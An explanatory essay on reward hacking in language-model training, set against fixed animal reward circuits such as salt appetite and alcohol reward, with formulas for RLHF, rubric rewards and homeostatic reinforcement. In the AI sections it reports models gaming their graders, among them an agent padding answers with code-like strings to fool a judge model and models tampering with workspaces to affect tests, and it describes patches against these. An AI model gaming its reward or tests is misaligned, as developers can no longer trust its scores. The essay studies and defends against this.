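# Fixed reward circuits and revisable reward models: does patching a reward stop reward hacking?

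## What it means for a reward to be fixed or revisable

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a reward (a number that rates the outcome), and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Animals learn partly in this way, and AI developers use the same principle to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The best-known failure of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which the learner exploits a flaw in the rule that assigns reward instead of doing the intended task.

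Such a flaw is easier to correct in an AI model than in an animal. Evolution shaped an animal's reward circuitry, the inherited brain circuits that make some outcomes rewarding without prior learning, and this circuitry changes little during the animal's life. Developers can revise an AI model's reward during training whenever they notice a problem. It is an open question whether these revisions stop reward hacking or mostly teach models to find the next flaw.

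### Policy, reward and learned value

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic loop with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, turns a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. After many attempts it learns a sensible behavior, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it. This learned behavior is its policy, and the rule that assigns rewards is the reward function. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training.

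Learned value is the learner's own estimate of the reward still to come. A room at 60°F with the heater running earns no reward yet, but its value is high because reward is close. Sugar and money illustrate the difference between reward and learned value. Babies like sweetness from birth, and newborns make more expressions of liking for sugar solution than for water, according to *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*. They have no such liking for banknotes. Money becomes appealing later, through association with food and other things that are rewarding in themselves, which is why *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* classes it as a secondary reward. If a currency collapses, people soon stop wanting the notes, but the collapse doesn't change how sweet sugar tastes.

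Many dopamine neurons carry a signal that corrects such estimates. They fire more when a reward is unexpected, at their usual rate when it comes as predicted, and less when a predicted reward doesn't come (Dudhabhate and Costa, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 2026). The match with theory is imperfect, since only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the original monkey recordings behaved this way, and some dopamine pathways look quite different.

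Whether a reward function is fixed or revisable depends on who besides the learner can rewrite it, and how fast. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a standard textbook, counts everything the learner cannot change at will as part of the environment. By that criterion, the reward computation belongs to the environment even when it takes place inside an animal's own body. The learner may know exactly how its reward works and still be unable to edit it, but someone else might be able to. Lambert notes that standard reinforcement learning treats reward as a static part of the world that the designer has to accept. Language-model training drops this assumption because the developer builds the reward.

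### Where a language model's reward comes from

Developers get the reward from a reward model, a rubric or a verifier, and often from some mixture of them.

A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences to score a policy's outputs. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links their choices to scores. In the notation of Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, it reads

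$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\big)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₀ and y₁ are the two responses, R(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to response y, exp is the exponential function, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₀ to y₁. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y₀ scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

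The formula doesn't capture why people preferred one answer to another, so if the annotators tended to pick longer answers, length will raise the score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the surface features that reward models pick up.

Training a policy against such a model is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy usually does not maximise the score alone. For each response it maximises

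$$R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy in training gives response y to prompt x, θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the model from which training started, and β is a number that the developer chooses. The logarithm is positive when the policy has become more inclined to give that response than it was at the start. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it equals the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of its starting point. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one lets it roam. Wolf and colleagues use a β of 0.0001, so a response that has become a hundred times likelier costs less than 0.0005 points of reward.

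The KL penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score outputs unlike any in that data, and its score can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. The penalty limits this only crudely, because a hack and a real improvement incur the same penalty if they shift the probabilities equally.

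A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge model, usually another language model, applies to score an output. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j(x, y) is 1 if response y meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. They had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, and gave a weight of 1.0 to essential ones, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to the avoidance of a known pitfall. Take a rubric with one essential, one important and one optional item. A response that misses only the important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. They also tried a single generic rubric for every prompt. It did worse than rubrics written for the particular question, because generic criteria missed the ways in which answers to that question tend to go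 wrong.

A verifier is a program that checks an output and assigns reward. It might compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run code through unit tests, which give the code set inputs and check the results. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is formally a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. In practice the categories overlap. The verifier in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks such as handling email and calendars, compares an agent's actions with a reference solution. It requires an exact match on details such as which email the agent replied to, but a judge model decides whether the wording of the reply is equivalent.

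### Loopholes, hacks and patches

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The reward for captures is a loophole, a flaw in the reward function that gives high reward to unwanted behaviour. Capturing pieces and losing the game is the hack, and changing the reward so that only wins count is a patch.

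Chess is an unusually easy case because winning is exactly what the designer wants, and a few lines of code can recognise a win. Hardly anything that people want from a language model is so easy to check, so a developer who patches one stand-in for the real goal normally ends up with another stand-in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy reward used in training. In these terms, hacking occurs when the policy shifts towards outputs that score well on the proxy but badly on the true objective. A patch changes the proxy, and whether it brings the proxy closer to the true objective depends on how well the developer understood what went wrong.

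### Three meanings of "the reward changed"

People say a reward has changed when the situation has changed, the learner has changed, or somebody has rewritten the reward rule. These three cases are easy to confuse when comparing brains with AI training.

Rolls (2025) observes in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that the taste of food is rewarding to a hungry animal. After a large meal, the same food is much less rewarding, but the reward function hasn't changed, because hunger was always one of its inputs. Similarly, the thermostat earns 0 at 65°F and 1 at 69°F under the same reward function.

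Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe an experiment that illustrates a change in learned value. Rats repeatedly saw a visual cue just before they got sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick and puts them off the food. Later they offered the rats a lever that produced the cue but no food. The rats pressed it repeatedly, so they were no longer seeking the cue as a route to sugar. Rigoli and Lennon would call this a change in the reward function, because they use the term for everything an individual has come to want for its own sake. On the narrower definition, which covers only the rule that generates the reward signal, the rats' reward function stayed the same and their learned values changed. If a learned value can outlast the reward that produced it, a policy may keep hacking for some time after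 a patch removes the reward for the hack.

The third possibility is to rewrite the rule, and only this counts as a patch. Rewriting an animal's innate rewards generally takes genetic change over generations, whereas AI training can rewrite a reward at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings. At each step, the model produces several answers, a second model uses them to write sharper criteria, and the system discards any criterion that does not distinguish between the answers. The same answer to the same question about the same recording may therefore score well early in training and badly later.

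We can test whether a reward rule has changed by holding the behaviour and the whole situation constant, including the state of the learner's body. If the reward still differs, the rule has changed.

### What a developer can do about a hack

The developer first has to notice the reward hacking, and the training record gives little help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies training in which a verifier supplies the reward, and assumes the developer has a complete log of prompts, responses, verdicts and the policy's internal updates. Suppose that either of two different sets of responses could be the correct one, and that the verifier's verdicts are compatible with both. Training would run identically in either case and leave the same log, so no method that uses only the log can tell which passing responses are hacks. Rising reward doesn't settle the question, because the share of hacks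 may be rising too. The developer needs other evidence, such as judgments from people who read the outputs or results from tests that weren't used in training.

Developers who find a hack can retrain the reward model on new human comparisons of the policy's latest outputs, so that it learns to score the hack lower. Doing this in repeated rounds is called iterated RLHF. A quicker option is to add a penalty for the offending feature, or a rubric item against it. With a weighted average like the one above, every added item increases the total weight and so slightly reduces the influence of all the older items.

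Developers can also repair the verifier. In *Gaia2*, an agent trained with the verifier learned to fill its answers with code-like strings that overwhelmed the judge model, which then passed answers it should have failed. Adding a style check stopped this. Other repairs prevent the policy from interfering with the grading. For the coding tasks in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers graded submissions in a separate environment so that a model could not affect the tests by tampering with its own workspace. They also removed leftover project history that might have exposed the reference solution.

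The same developers had a judge model examine submissions that passed the tests, and gave zero reward to those it classed as hacks. A zero typically pushes the policy away from the behaviour, provided that other attempts at the same task scored higher. A developer could instead discard such rollouts, but the policy would then learn nothing from them.

Finally, the developer can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved before it learned the hack. Wolf and colleagues describe restarting from the original model in every round, continuing from the latest one, and blending the two. Continuing saves computation but risks keeping bad habits that later training cannot remove. Restarting loses whatever useful things the policy had learned. Returning to a checkpoint and discarding rollouts both leave the reward function unchanged, so the policy may well find the loophole again if it is still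 open.

### Two predictions

Wolf and colleagues ask whether repeated retraining resolves overoptimisation, only delays it, or brings it back in new forms. The same question applies to every kind of patch, and the possible answers amount to two competing predictions.

On the optimistic view, patches accumulate. Each one removes a source of easy reward, and the remaining loopholes get harder to find, until honest work is the easiest way to get a high score. This requires developers to close loopholes faster than the policy gets better at finding them, and to open few new ones, but it doesn't require a perfect reward function.

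The pessimistic prediction is that each patch moves the policy to another loophole. Wang and colleagues lean toward this view. They consider ad-hoc patches insufficient and argue that policies and their evaluators often develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

Under both predictions, the reward can dip after a patch and then recover, so the reward curve is not enough to tell them apart. If patches accumulate, an independent measure of quality should improve as the reward recovers, and new hacks should become rarer. If the policy is only moving between loopholes, the reward will recover but quality will not improve, and inspecting the outputs will show that a different hack has replaced the old one.

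## Salt-deprived rats: what stays fixed in the brain's reward circuitry and what changes

Comparing animals with AI models in this way assumes that an animal's reward function stays the same throughout its life. An experiment on rats and salt is probably consistent with this assumption, even though the rats went from avoiding a cue to eagerly approaching it within about a day. The rats' bodies had changed, but the reward rule probably had not. Some other changes during an animal's life are harder to reconcile with a fixed reward function.

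### The experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into their mouths. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, flowed into the rat's mouth. A second lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The liquid came whatever the rat did. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

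The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce a strong appetite for salt within a day. None of the rats had been short of salt before. The next day the levers appeared again, but without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and began to sniff and nibble it within seconds. They pressed it more than eleven times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever.

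The rats tasted the strong salt again only after this test. They showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure, such as licking their paws, as on any previous day, and less than half as many signs of disgust. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

Twelve rats is a small sample, and Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another metal lever attractive. But the effect was large, appeared in essentially every rat, and did not spread to the third lever. It also agrees with earlier work described in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), in which rats tasted salt mixed into a bitter or sour liquid. When these rats later became salt-deficient, they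 sought out that liquid even without salt in it.

### Why past reward cannot explain it

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the learner keeps a value V for each cue and moves it a little towards each reward it receives:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate. If the salt gives a reward of −1, α is 0.1 and V starts at 0, then V is −0.995 after 50 pairings. The injections don't change V, so the learner should still avoid the lever when it next appears. No salt arrives during the test, so r is 0 and V rises towards 0 without becoming positive. This learner might stop avoiding the lever, but it would have no reason to run over and gnaw it.

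Giving the learner information about the state of its body doesn't solve the problem either, because it has never been short of salt. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, rejects two other explanations in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), a post he has since replaced. The rats had never seen another rat near a lever, so they weren't imitating anyone. They also couldn't have inherited a reflex to approach the lever, because the researchers had arbitrarily chosen to pair it with salt.

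Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, argues that the rats' behavior combined a learned prediction with an inherited circuit. The rats had learned that the lever meant salt was coming, and this prediction was the same before and after the injections. The circuit, in the hypothalamus or brainstem, receives the prediction along with signals about the body's sodium. It makes the prospect of very strong salt unpleasant when sodium is normal and attractive when sodium is low, so the rats did not need to learn that salt is good for them when they are deficient.

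Robinson and Berridge also think that the brain combines a learned association with the body's current state, but they describe the result as "wanting", a pull towards a cue that can differ from its learned value. In their formula, the brain adds the logarithm of a factor κ to the learned value. If κ is 1, the total equals the learned value. If the learned value is −1 and κ rises to 20, the total becomes about +2. κ must apply specifically to salt, since the sugar lever became no more attractive.

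The two accounts emphasise different parts of the brain. Robinson and Berridge examined 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The combination of salt cue and salt deficiency raised Fos most in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Fos also rose strongly in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. But a circuit elsewhere could have caused this activity, so the result does not show where in the brain the rule that makes salt attractive is located.

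### When the rats don't adjust

Animals don't always respond to a new bodily need as well as the salt-deprived rats did. Byrnes contrasts the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with both devices disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have been far more useful to them. Only rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

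Byrnes suspects that the difference is mostly due to timing. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew. In the thirst experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that the inherited circuits get strong predictions only about what is about to happen, and that learned values have to guide the earlier steps. In a related study by Balleine, rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, still following the value they had learned while hungry. But they rarely opened the flap to the food, because that last step followed their current needs.

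Robinson and Berridge put more weight on the type of cue. They cite an older report that salt deficiency directly increased pressing on a lever associated with salt, and suggest that the lever itself had become attractive. Either way, a change in what is rewarding may affect some of an animal's behaviour immediately and the rest only after new experience.

### Reward as movement towards a set point

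Seawater is unpleasant to most animals but attractive to one that is short of sodium, and warmth feels better to someone who is cold. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* uses the term "alliesthesia" for this dependence of pleasure on bodily need.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn the idea into a formula. They describe the body by a list of quantities that it regulates, such as temperature and blood glucose. Each has a set point, which is its ideal level. The "drive" measures how far the body is from all its set points:

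$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

H_t is the state of the body at time t, N is the number of regulated quantities, h_{i,t} is the current level of quantity i, and h_i^* is its set point. The numbers m and n determine how steeply the drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the body by K_t, its reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

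With a single quantity, setting n to 4 and m to 2 makes the drive equal to the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for sodium is 100 and a drink supplies 10 units. An animal at 80 moves to 90, so its drive falls from 400 to 100 and the reward is +300. An animal already at 100 moves to 110, so its drive rises from 0 to 100 and the reward is −100. At 95 the reward is 0, because the animal moves from 5 units below the set point to 5 units above it. The same drink can therefore be very rewarding or unpleasant, even though the rule hasn't changed.

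Under this formula, an animal can't gain extra reward by starving itself first, even though eating is more rewarding when it is hungry. Moving from 100 down to 80 loses 400 units of reward, and moving back gains only 400. If the animal also values later rewards slightly less than immediate ones, the round trip is a net loss. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with such discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points.

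This proof assumes that the animal correctly predicts how an outcome will affect its body. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that because digestion is slow, the brain estimates this effect from taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered directly into the stomach. Conversely, saccharin tastes like food but contains no energy. An animal's reward is therefore also a proxy, and it can have loopholes.

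Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, fitted a homeostatic reinforcement model to the behaviour of salt-deficient rats. When these rats can choose between sodium chloride and potassium chloride, only about a tenth of what they drink is potassium chloride. But rats with no experience of lithium chloride can't distinguish it from sodium chloride, probably because both stimulate the same taste fibres. Lithium chloride therefore triggers the reward for salt without supplying any sodium, and it makes the rats ill.

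The formula alone explains why a salt-deficient rat enjoys salt once it tastes it. Explaining why the rats ran to the lever beforehand also requires a learner that applies the formula to an expected taste. Keramati and Gutkin describe such a learner, which predicts the taste that will follow an action and calculates the reward from the current state of its body. Byrnes doubts that a brain could run its whole reward calculation on imagined events, because the real calculation draws on thousands of pain receptors, circulating hormones and several brain regions. He thinks it more likely that inherited circuits respond to a limited set of predictions as they arise.

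### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes extends this explanation to the whole brain in *Two subsystems*, part of an online series he last revised in January 2026. His "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. At first its output is more or less random, but it becomes useful through experience. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific rules that evolved. For example, one rule might make food more rewarding when the body is undernourished. The steering subsystem triggers some behaviour directly and sends the reward signals that train the learning subsystem.

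A mouse that sees a dark shape expanding overhead runs away, because the shape may be a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this reaction on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns how to represent the world and the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will represent such shapes. The steering subsystem therefore needs simple senses of its own, and the brain does have a second visual system in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem.

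The reverse problem is how a fixed rule can respond to something learned, such as a lever the rat associates with salt. Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. One might receive input from many neurons in the cortex and learn which patterns tend to come just before the taste of salt. Once trained, it can signal that salt is coming when the rat sees the lever, and the steering subsystem can react without representing levers at all.

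The best new evidence for the division comes from surveys of cell types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons in the mouse brain, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. The cortex repeats much the same set of cell types across its areas. We would expect this if the cortex runs a general learning method and the deeper regions contain many separate inherited rules. Experiments on rodents also link particular groups of cells to particular drives, such as thirst, itch and nausea.

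Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and for help with the writing, so their paper is not an independent confirmation. The variety of cells is also better evidence that these circuits are specialised than that they are fixed, because a specialised circuit could still change with experience. An essay in the magazine Asterisk is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls his theory "far from validated in its details". The Thought Assessors in particular are still largely hypothetical.

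Critics often object that the division revives the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which mammals added a thinking brain on top of an old reptilian one. Byrnes agrees that theory is wrong, and replies that both of his subsystems are ancient. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of each, and even fruit flies have a learning centre that receives teaching signals. The exact boundary between the subsystems is less settled: Chen and Macosko count the pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain, as part of the steering subsystem, whereas Byrnes usually describes that subsystem as just the hypothalamus and brainstem.

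Byrnes wrote in 2020 that the genome had successfully "installed" in rats the goal of eating salt when they need it. A comment on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* objected that evolution selected rats for genetic fitness, but rats have no concept of fitness. Instead, they ended up with circuits that make certain imagined states attractive. Even if these circuits never change, they are only a stand-in for what evolution selected for.

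### What does change within a lifetime

Chen and Macosko accept that the steering subsystem can change. They compare such changes to updating a variable in a computer program, and contrast them with the open-ended learning in the cortex. If the comparison is right, evolution produced the program, including the rule for when to update the variable. Some of the known changes fit this description better than others.

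In conditioned taste aversion, an animal that gets sick a few hours after eating a new food often comes to find the taste revolting. If the taste itself now produces less reward, the reward rule has changed by the test in the previous section, since the same food in the same body gives a different result. If the animal only expects something bad to follow, the food's learned value has changed but the rule has not. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because the animal avoids the food in both cases. Facial expressions don't settle it either. Most of Robinson and Berridge's salt-deficient rats showed signs of pleasure at the lever alone, so an expectation can produce the same expressions as a taste.

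On either interpretation, the animal is following an inherited rule to avoid tastes that came before sickness, which works like a patch written in advance. The rule can protect a rat from lithium after one bad experience, even though none of its ancestors had to deal with bottled lithium chloride. But it depends on the animal feeling sick fairly soon, so it offers little protection against a food that causes painless damage over several years.

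**Liking as a draft.** Sweetness is pleasant before the body has had time to find out whether the food is nutritious. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that this immediate pleasure is a provisional estimate of the food's worth, which the brain later cancels when the gut has done its own assessment. He writes the learner's prediction error, the signal that corrects its values, as

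$$\delta_t = r_{s_t} + \left[\phi_{s_{t+1}} - \phi_{s_t}\right] + V_{s_{t+1}} - V_{s_t}$$

Here s_t is the situation at time t, r is the reward from digestion, φ is the draft estimate based on taste, and V is the learned value. For example, when an animal tastes a very sweet food with no nutritional value, φ rises from 0 to 2, which gives an immediate boost of 2. When digestion yields nothing, φ drops back to 0, which takes the boost away. With experience, V settles at −2 for the period between tasting and digestion, so the total, V + φ, is 0, which is what the food is really worth.

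The draft speeds up learning. Dayan simulated an animal that found food on 30% of trials and got the reward from digestion ten steps later. It learned slowly from digestion alone and much faster with an accurate draft. The method comes from AI research, where extra rewards meant to guide a learner had led to unwanted behavior, such as riding a simulated bicycle in small circles. Because φ enters only as a difference, a learner that circles back to its starting point gains nothing from φ.

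In Dayan's account, the reward rule stays fixed. The animal may go on liking the sweet taste while a learned value cancels the effect on its choices. His evidence comes partly from experiments in which an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach. These suggest that what the gut detects influences long-run consumption more than taste does. But the account fits Byrnes's map of the brain rather poorly. Dayan associates liking with parts of the cortex, striatum and pallidum, and Byrnes assigns the cortex and striatum to the learning subsystem.

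Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise until they can reproduce it. According to the essay in *Asterisk*, dopamine neurons in the bird's brain signal whether each note moved closer to the memorised song or further from it. Two birds with different tutors could therefore sing the same note and get different rewards. Because experience supplies part of the reward function, the claim that reward is fixed at birth is too strong. The birds inherit instructions to copy a tutor and to suppress the error signals while singing to a mate.

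**Puberty and parenthood.** At puberty, animals start to find potential mates attractive, and many mammals become strongly drawn to newborns when they have their own. Part of this resembles hunger, because hormone levels are an input to the reward rule. But puberty, pregnancy and lactation also remodel the hypothalamus. To the extent that the new wiring remains after the hormones subside, the rule has changed during the animal's life, though the change follows an inherited schedule and depends little on the animal's earlier behaviour. Chen and Macosko list body fat and social dominance as other triggers for changes in the strength of competing drives.

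**Repeated salt depletion.** Rats that have run short of salt several times may keep consuming more of it even after their sodium has recovered. Keramati and Gutkin's formula can represent this as a higher set point. If the set point for sodium moves from 100 to 110, an animal at 100 that takes in 10 units gets a reward of +100, where it previously got −100. The animal's bodily state and the drink are the same in both cases, so the reward rule itself has changed. This is about as close as an animal comes to having its reward revised by experience. Even so, the revision follows an inherited rule that makes obvious sense, since an animal that has often lacked salt will probably lack it again.

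### How far the premise holds

An animal's reward function is not literally fixed for life. Songbirds learn part of theirs by listening, and hormones and repeated shortages can change how rewarding the same outcome is. The change in the salt experiment is the easiest to reconcile with a fixed rule, even though it looks the most dramatic.

The premise holds in a narrower form. A developer who finds a model exploiting its reward can write a correction that nobody had planned when training began. An animal's reward, unless drugs alter it, changes only in ways that have already evolved, in response to triggers that mattered to its ancestors.

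The difference matters when the environment changes in an unprecedented way. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate by day length. They inherited no way to correct the mismatch, and evolution may take many generations to produce one.

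## Alcohol: how a loophole in an inherited reward circuit gets repaired

Alcohol produces a mismatch like this in humans. People can find drinking very rewarding even while it ruins their health, and they can't simply decide to enjoy it less. Some populations have evolved partial protection over thousands of years. Within a single lifetime, people have to rely on habits, social rules and, increasingly, medicines.

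### How alcohol triggers reward

Food raises dopamine signalling mostly through the senses and the gut, which provide some evidence that the food is nutritious. Alcohol acts more directly, passing from the blood into the brain and making dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire faster. It does this partly by acting on those neurons and partly by releasing the brain's own opioids, which quieten the cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons. More dopamine then reaches the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum that responded most strongly in the salt-deprived rats.

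The size of this effect depends on how much alcohol reaches the brain and hardly at all on whether drinking benefits the body. It may also distort the dopamine signal that corrects learned values. If alcohol adds dopamine even when the drinker fully expected its effect, each drink may register as better than predicted, and the learned value of drinking may keep rising.

Alcohol has some value as food. It supplies about seven kilocalories per gram, and fermentation preserves food and can make it more nutritious (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2010, *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations*). A mild liking for alcohol may therefore have done our ancestors little harm. The loophole matters at higher doses, when drinking is still rewarding even though the damage far outweighs the benefit of the calories.

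### Two gene variants that make drinking unpleasant

The liver breaks down alcohol in two steps. One group of enzymes turns it into toxic acetaldehyde, and a second group turns the acetaldehyde into harmless acetate. The gene ADH1B encodes part of an enzyme for the first step, and ALDH2 encodes the main enzyme for the second. If the first step is unusually fast or the second unusually slow, acetaldehyde can build up, which turns the drinker's face red and may make them feel sick.

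A variant of ALDH2 makes the second enzyme almost inactive. It makes up roughly 11 to 28% of copies of the gene in East Asian populations and is essentially absent in Europeans and Africans, according to *Alcohol consumption*, a 2026 review. A variant of ADH1B speeds up the first step. *Genes Encoding Enzymes Involved in Ethanol Metabolism* reports that among Japanese alcoholics who went to hospital a day after drinking heavily, those without the fast variant still had a good deal of alcohol in their blood, while those with it had very little. The usual explanation for the fast variant's protective effect is that rapid breakdown of alcohol raises acetaldehyde, at least briefly.

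Both variants greatly reduce the risk of alcohol dependence. *Biology, Genetics, and Environment* reports a meta-analysis of Asian samples in which one copy of the inactive ALDH2 variant multiplied the odds of dependence by 0.22, and two copies by 0.12. If 10% of people without the variant became dependent, about 2.4% of people with one copy and 1.3% of people with two would. Among people with normal ALDH2, one copy of the fast ADH1B variant multiplied the odds by 0.26, and two copies by 0.20. The ADH1B variant seems to protect Europeans less, perhaps because of differences in their social environment or in nearby genes.

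Two copies of the inactive ALDH2 variant almost entirely prevent alcohol dependence. *Combinations of alcohol-induced flushing with genetic polymorphisms of alcohol and aldehyde dehydrogenases* compared 3,721 alcohol-dependent men in Japan with 610 other men. None of the dependent men had two copies, while 42 of the other 610 did.

A single copy is easier to overcome, and 600 of the dependent men had one. Of the dependent men, 553, possibly including some of those 600, had flushed in the past but no longer did. Former flushers had 15.5 times the odds of dependence of current flushers, and nearly the same odds as men who had never flushed. This suggests that the unpleasant reaction can wear off in people who keep drinking. It doesn't prove that losing the flush leads to dependence, because heavy drinking may itself have made the flush fade.

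Both variants change the body's response to alcohol so that drinking makes people feel ill, and the brain's much older aversion to feeling ill then discourages drinking. Alcohol still raises dopamine, so in AI terms the variants add a penalty for the hack without closing the loophole.

### Did drinking cause the variants to spread?

Peng and colleagues measured how common the fast ADH1B variant was in 2,275 people from 38 East Asian populations. It made up 98.5% of the copies of the gene in Zhejiang, on China's south-eastern coast, but only 14% among Tibetans. In 14 regions of China, the variant tended to be more common where rice farming had begun earlier (a correlation of 0.77). Peng and colleagues estimate that it appeared between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago, around the time rice farming spread, and propose that it protected early farmers from the effects of rice-based alcohol.

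The date is less certain than this range suggests. When a new variant appears, its carriers share the same stretch of DNA around it. Later generations reshuffle this stretch, so researchers can estimate the variant's age from the amount of reshuffling. DNA on one side of the variant gave an age of 7,300 to 9,900 years, but DNA on the other side gave 115,000 to 209,000 years. Peng and colleagues set the older estimate aside because reshuffling is too rare on that side for the method to work well.

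*Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* used a different method, comparing DNA from Han Chinese people in Beijing with simulated populations. It practically rules out the possibility that the variant became common by chance. It estimates that the variant gave an advantage of 3.6% per generation (plausible range 0.9 to 19%) and is 11,100 years old (plausible range 1,900 to 42,900).

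Most researchers accept that selection favoured the variant in East Asia, but they disagree about why. *Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations* finds that selection also favoured it separately in Southwest Asia, and considers resistance to alcoholism unlikely to be the reason in itself. One reason for doubt is that dependence often does its worst damage after people have had children. Farming also changed people's diets and exposed them to new diseases, and the enzyme acts on substances other than ethanol. *High diversity and no significant selection signal of human ADH1B gene* finds no clear sign of selection in Tibet, as we would expect if the cause was linked to lowland farming, but this doesn't show whether that cause was alcohol.

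The dispute affects how well the analogy with patching works. If drinking drove the spread of the variant, evolution slowly repaired a loophole, but if something else did, the protection against alcoholism was only a side effect.

### How long a repair takes

We can estimate the speed of such a repair with a simple model in which a variant leaves slightly more copies of itself in each generation than the alternative does:

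$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1+s)^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here p₀ is the variant's initial share of all copies of the gene, p_t is its share after t generations, and s is its advantage per generation. For the variant to go from 1% to 50%, the ratio on the left has to rise from 1/99 to 1. With an advantage of 2%, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.02} \approx 230 \text{ generations}$$

or some 6,400 years if a generation lasts 28 years. An advantage of 3.6% would shorten this to about 130 generations, or 3,600 years.

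Even these figures leave out the hardest part, which is spreading from a single copy to 1%. The first few carriers of a new mutation may happen to have no children or not to pass it on, so a mutation with a 2% advantage still has a roughly 96% chance of disappearing.

The loophole can get worse while natural selection is repairing it. Cheap distilled spirits have been widely available for only a few centuries. In 15 generations, or about 420 years, a protective gene variant with a 2% reproductive advantage would rise in frequency from 1% to 1.3%.

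### Restraint, norms and taxes

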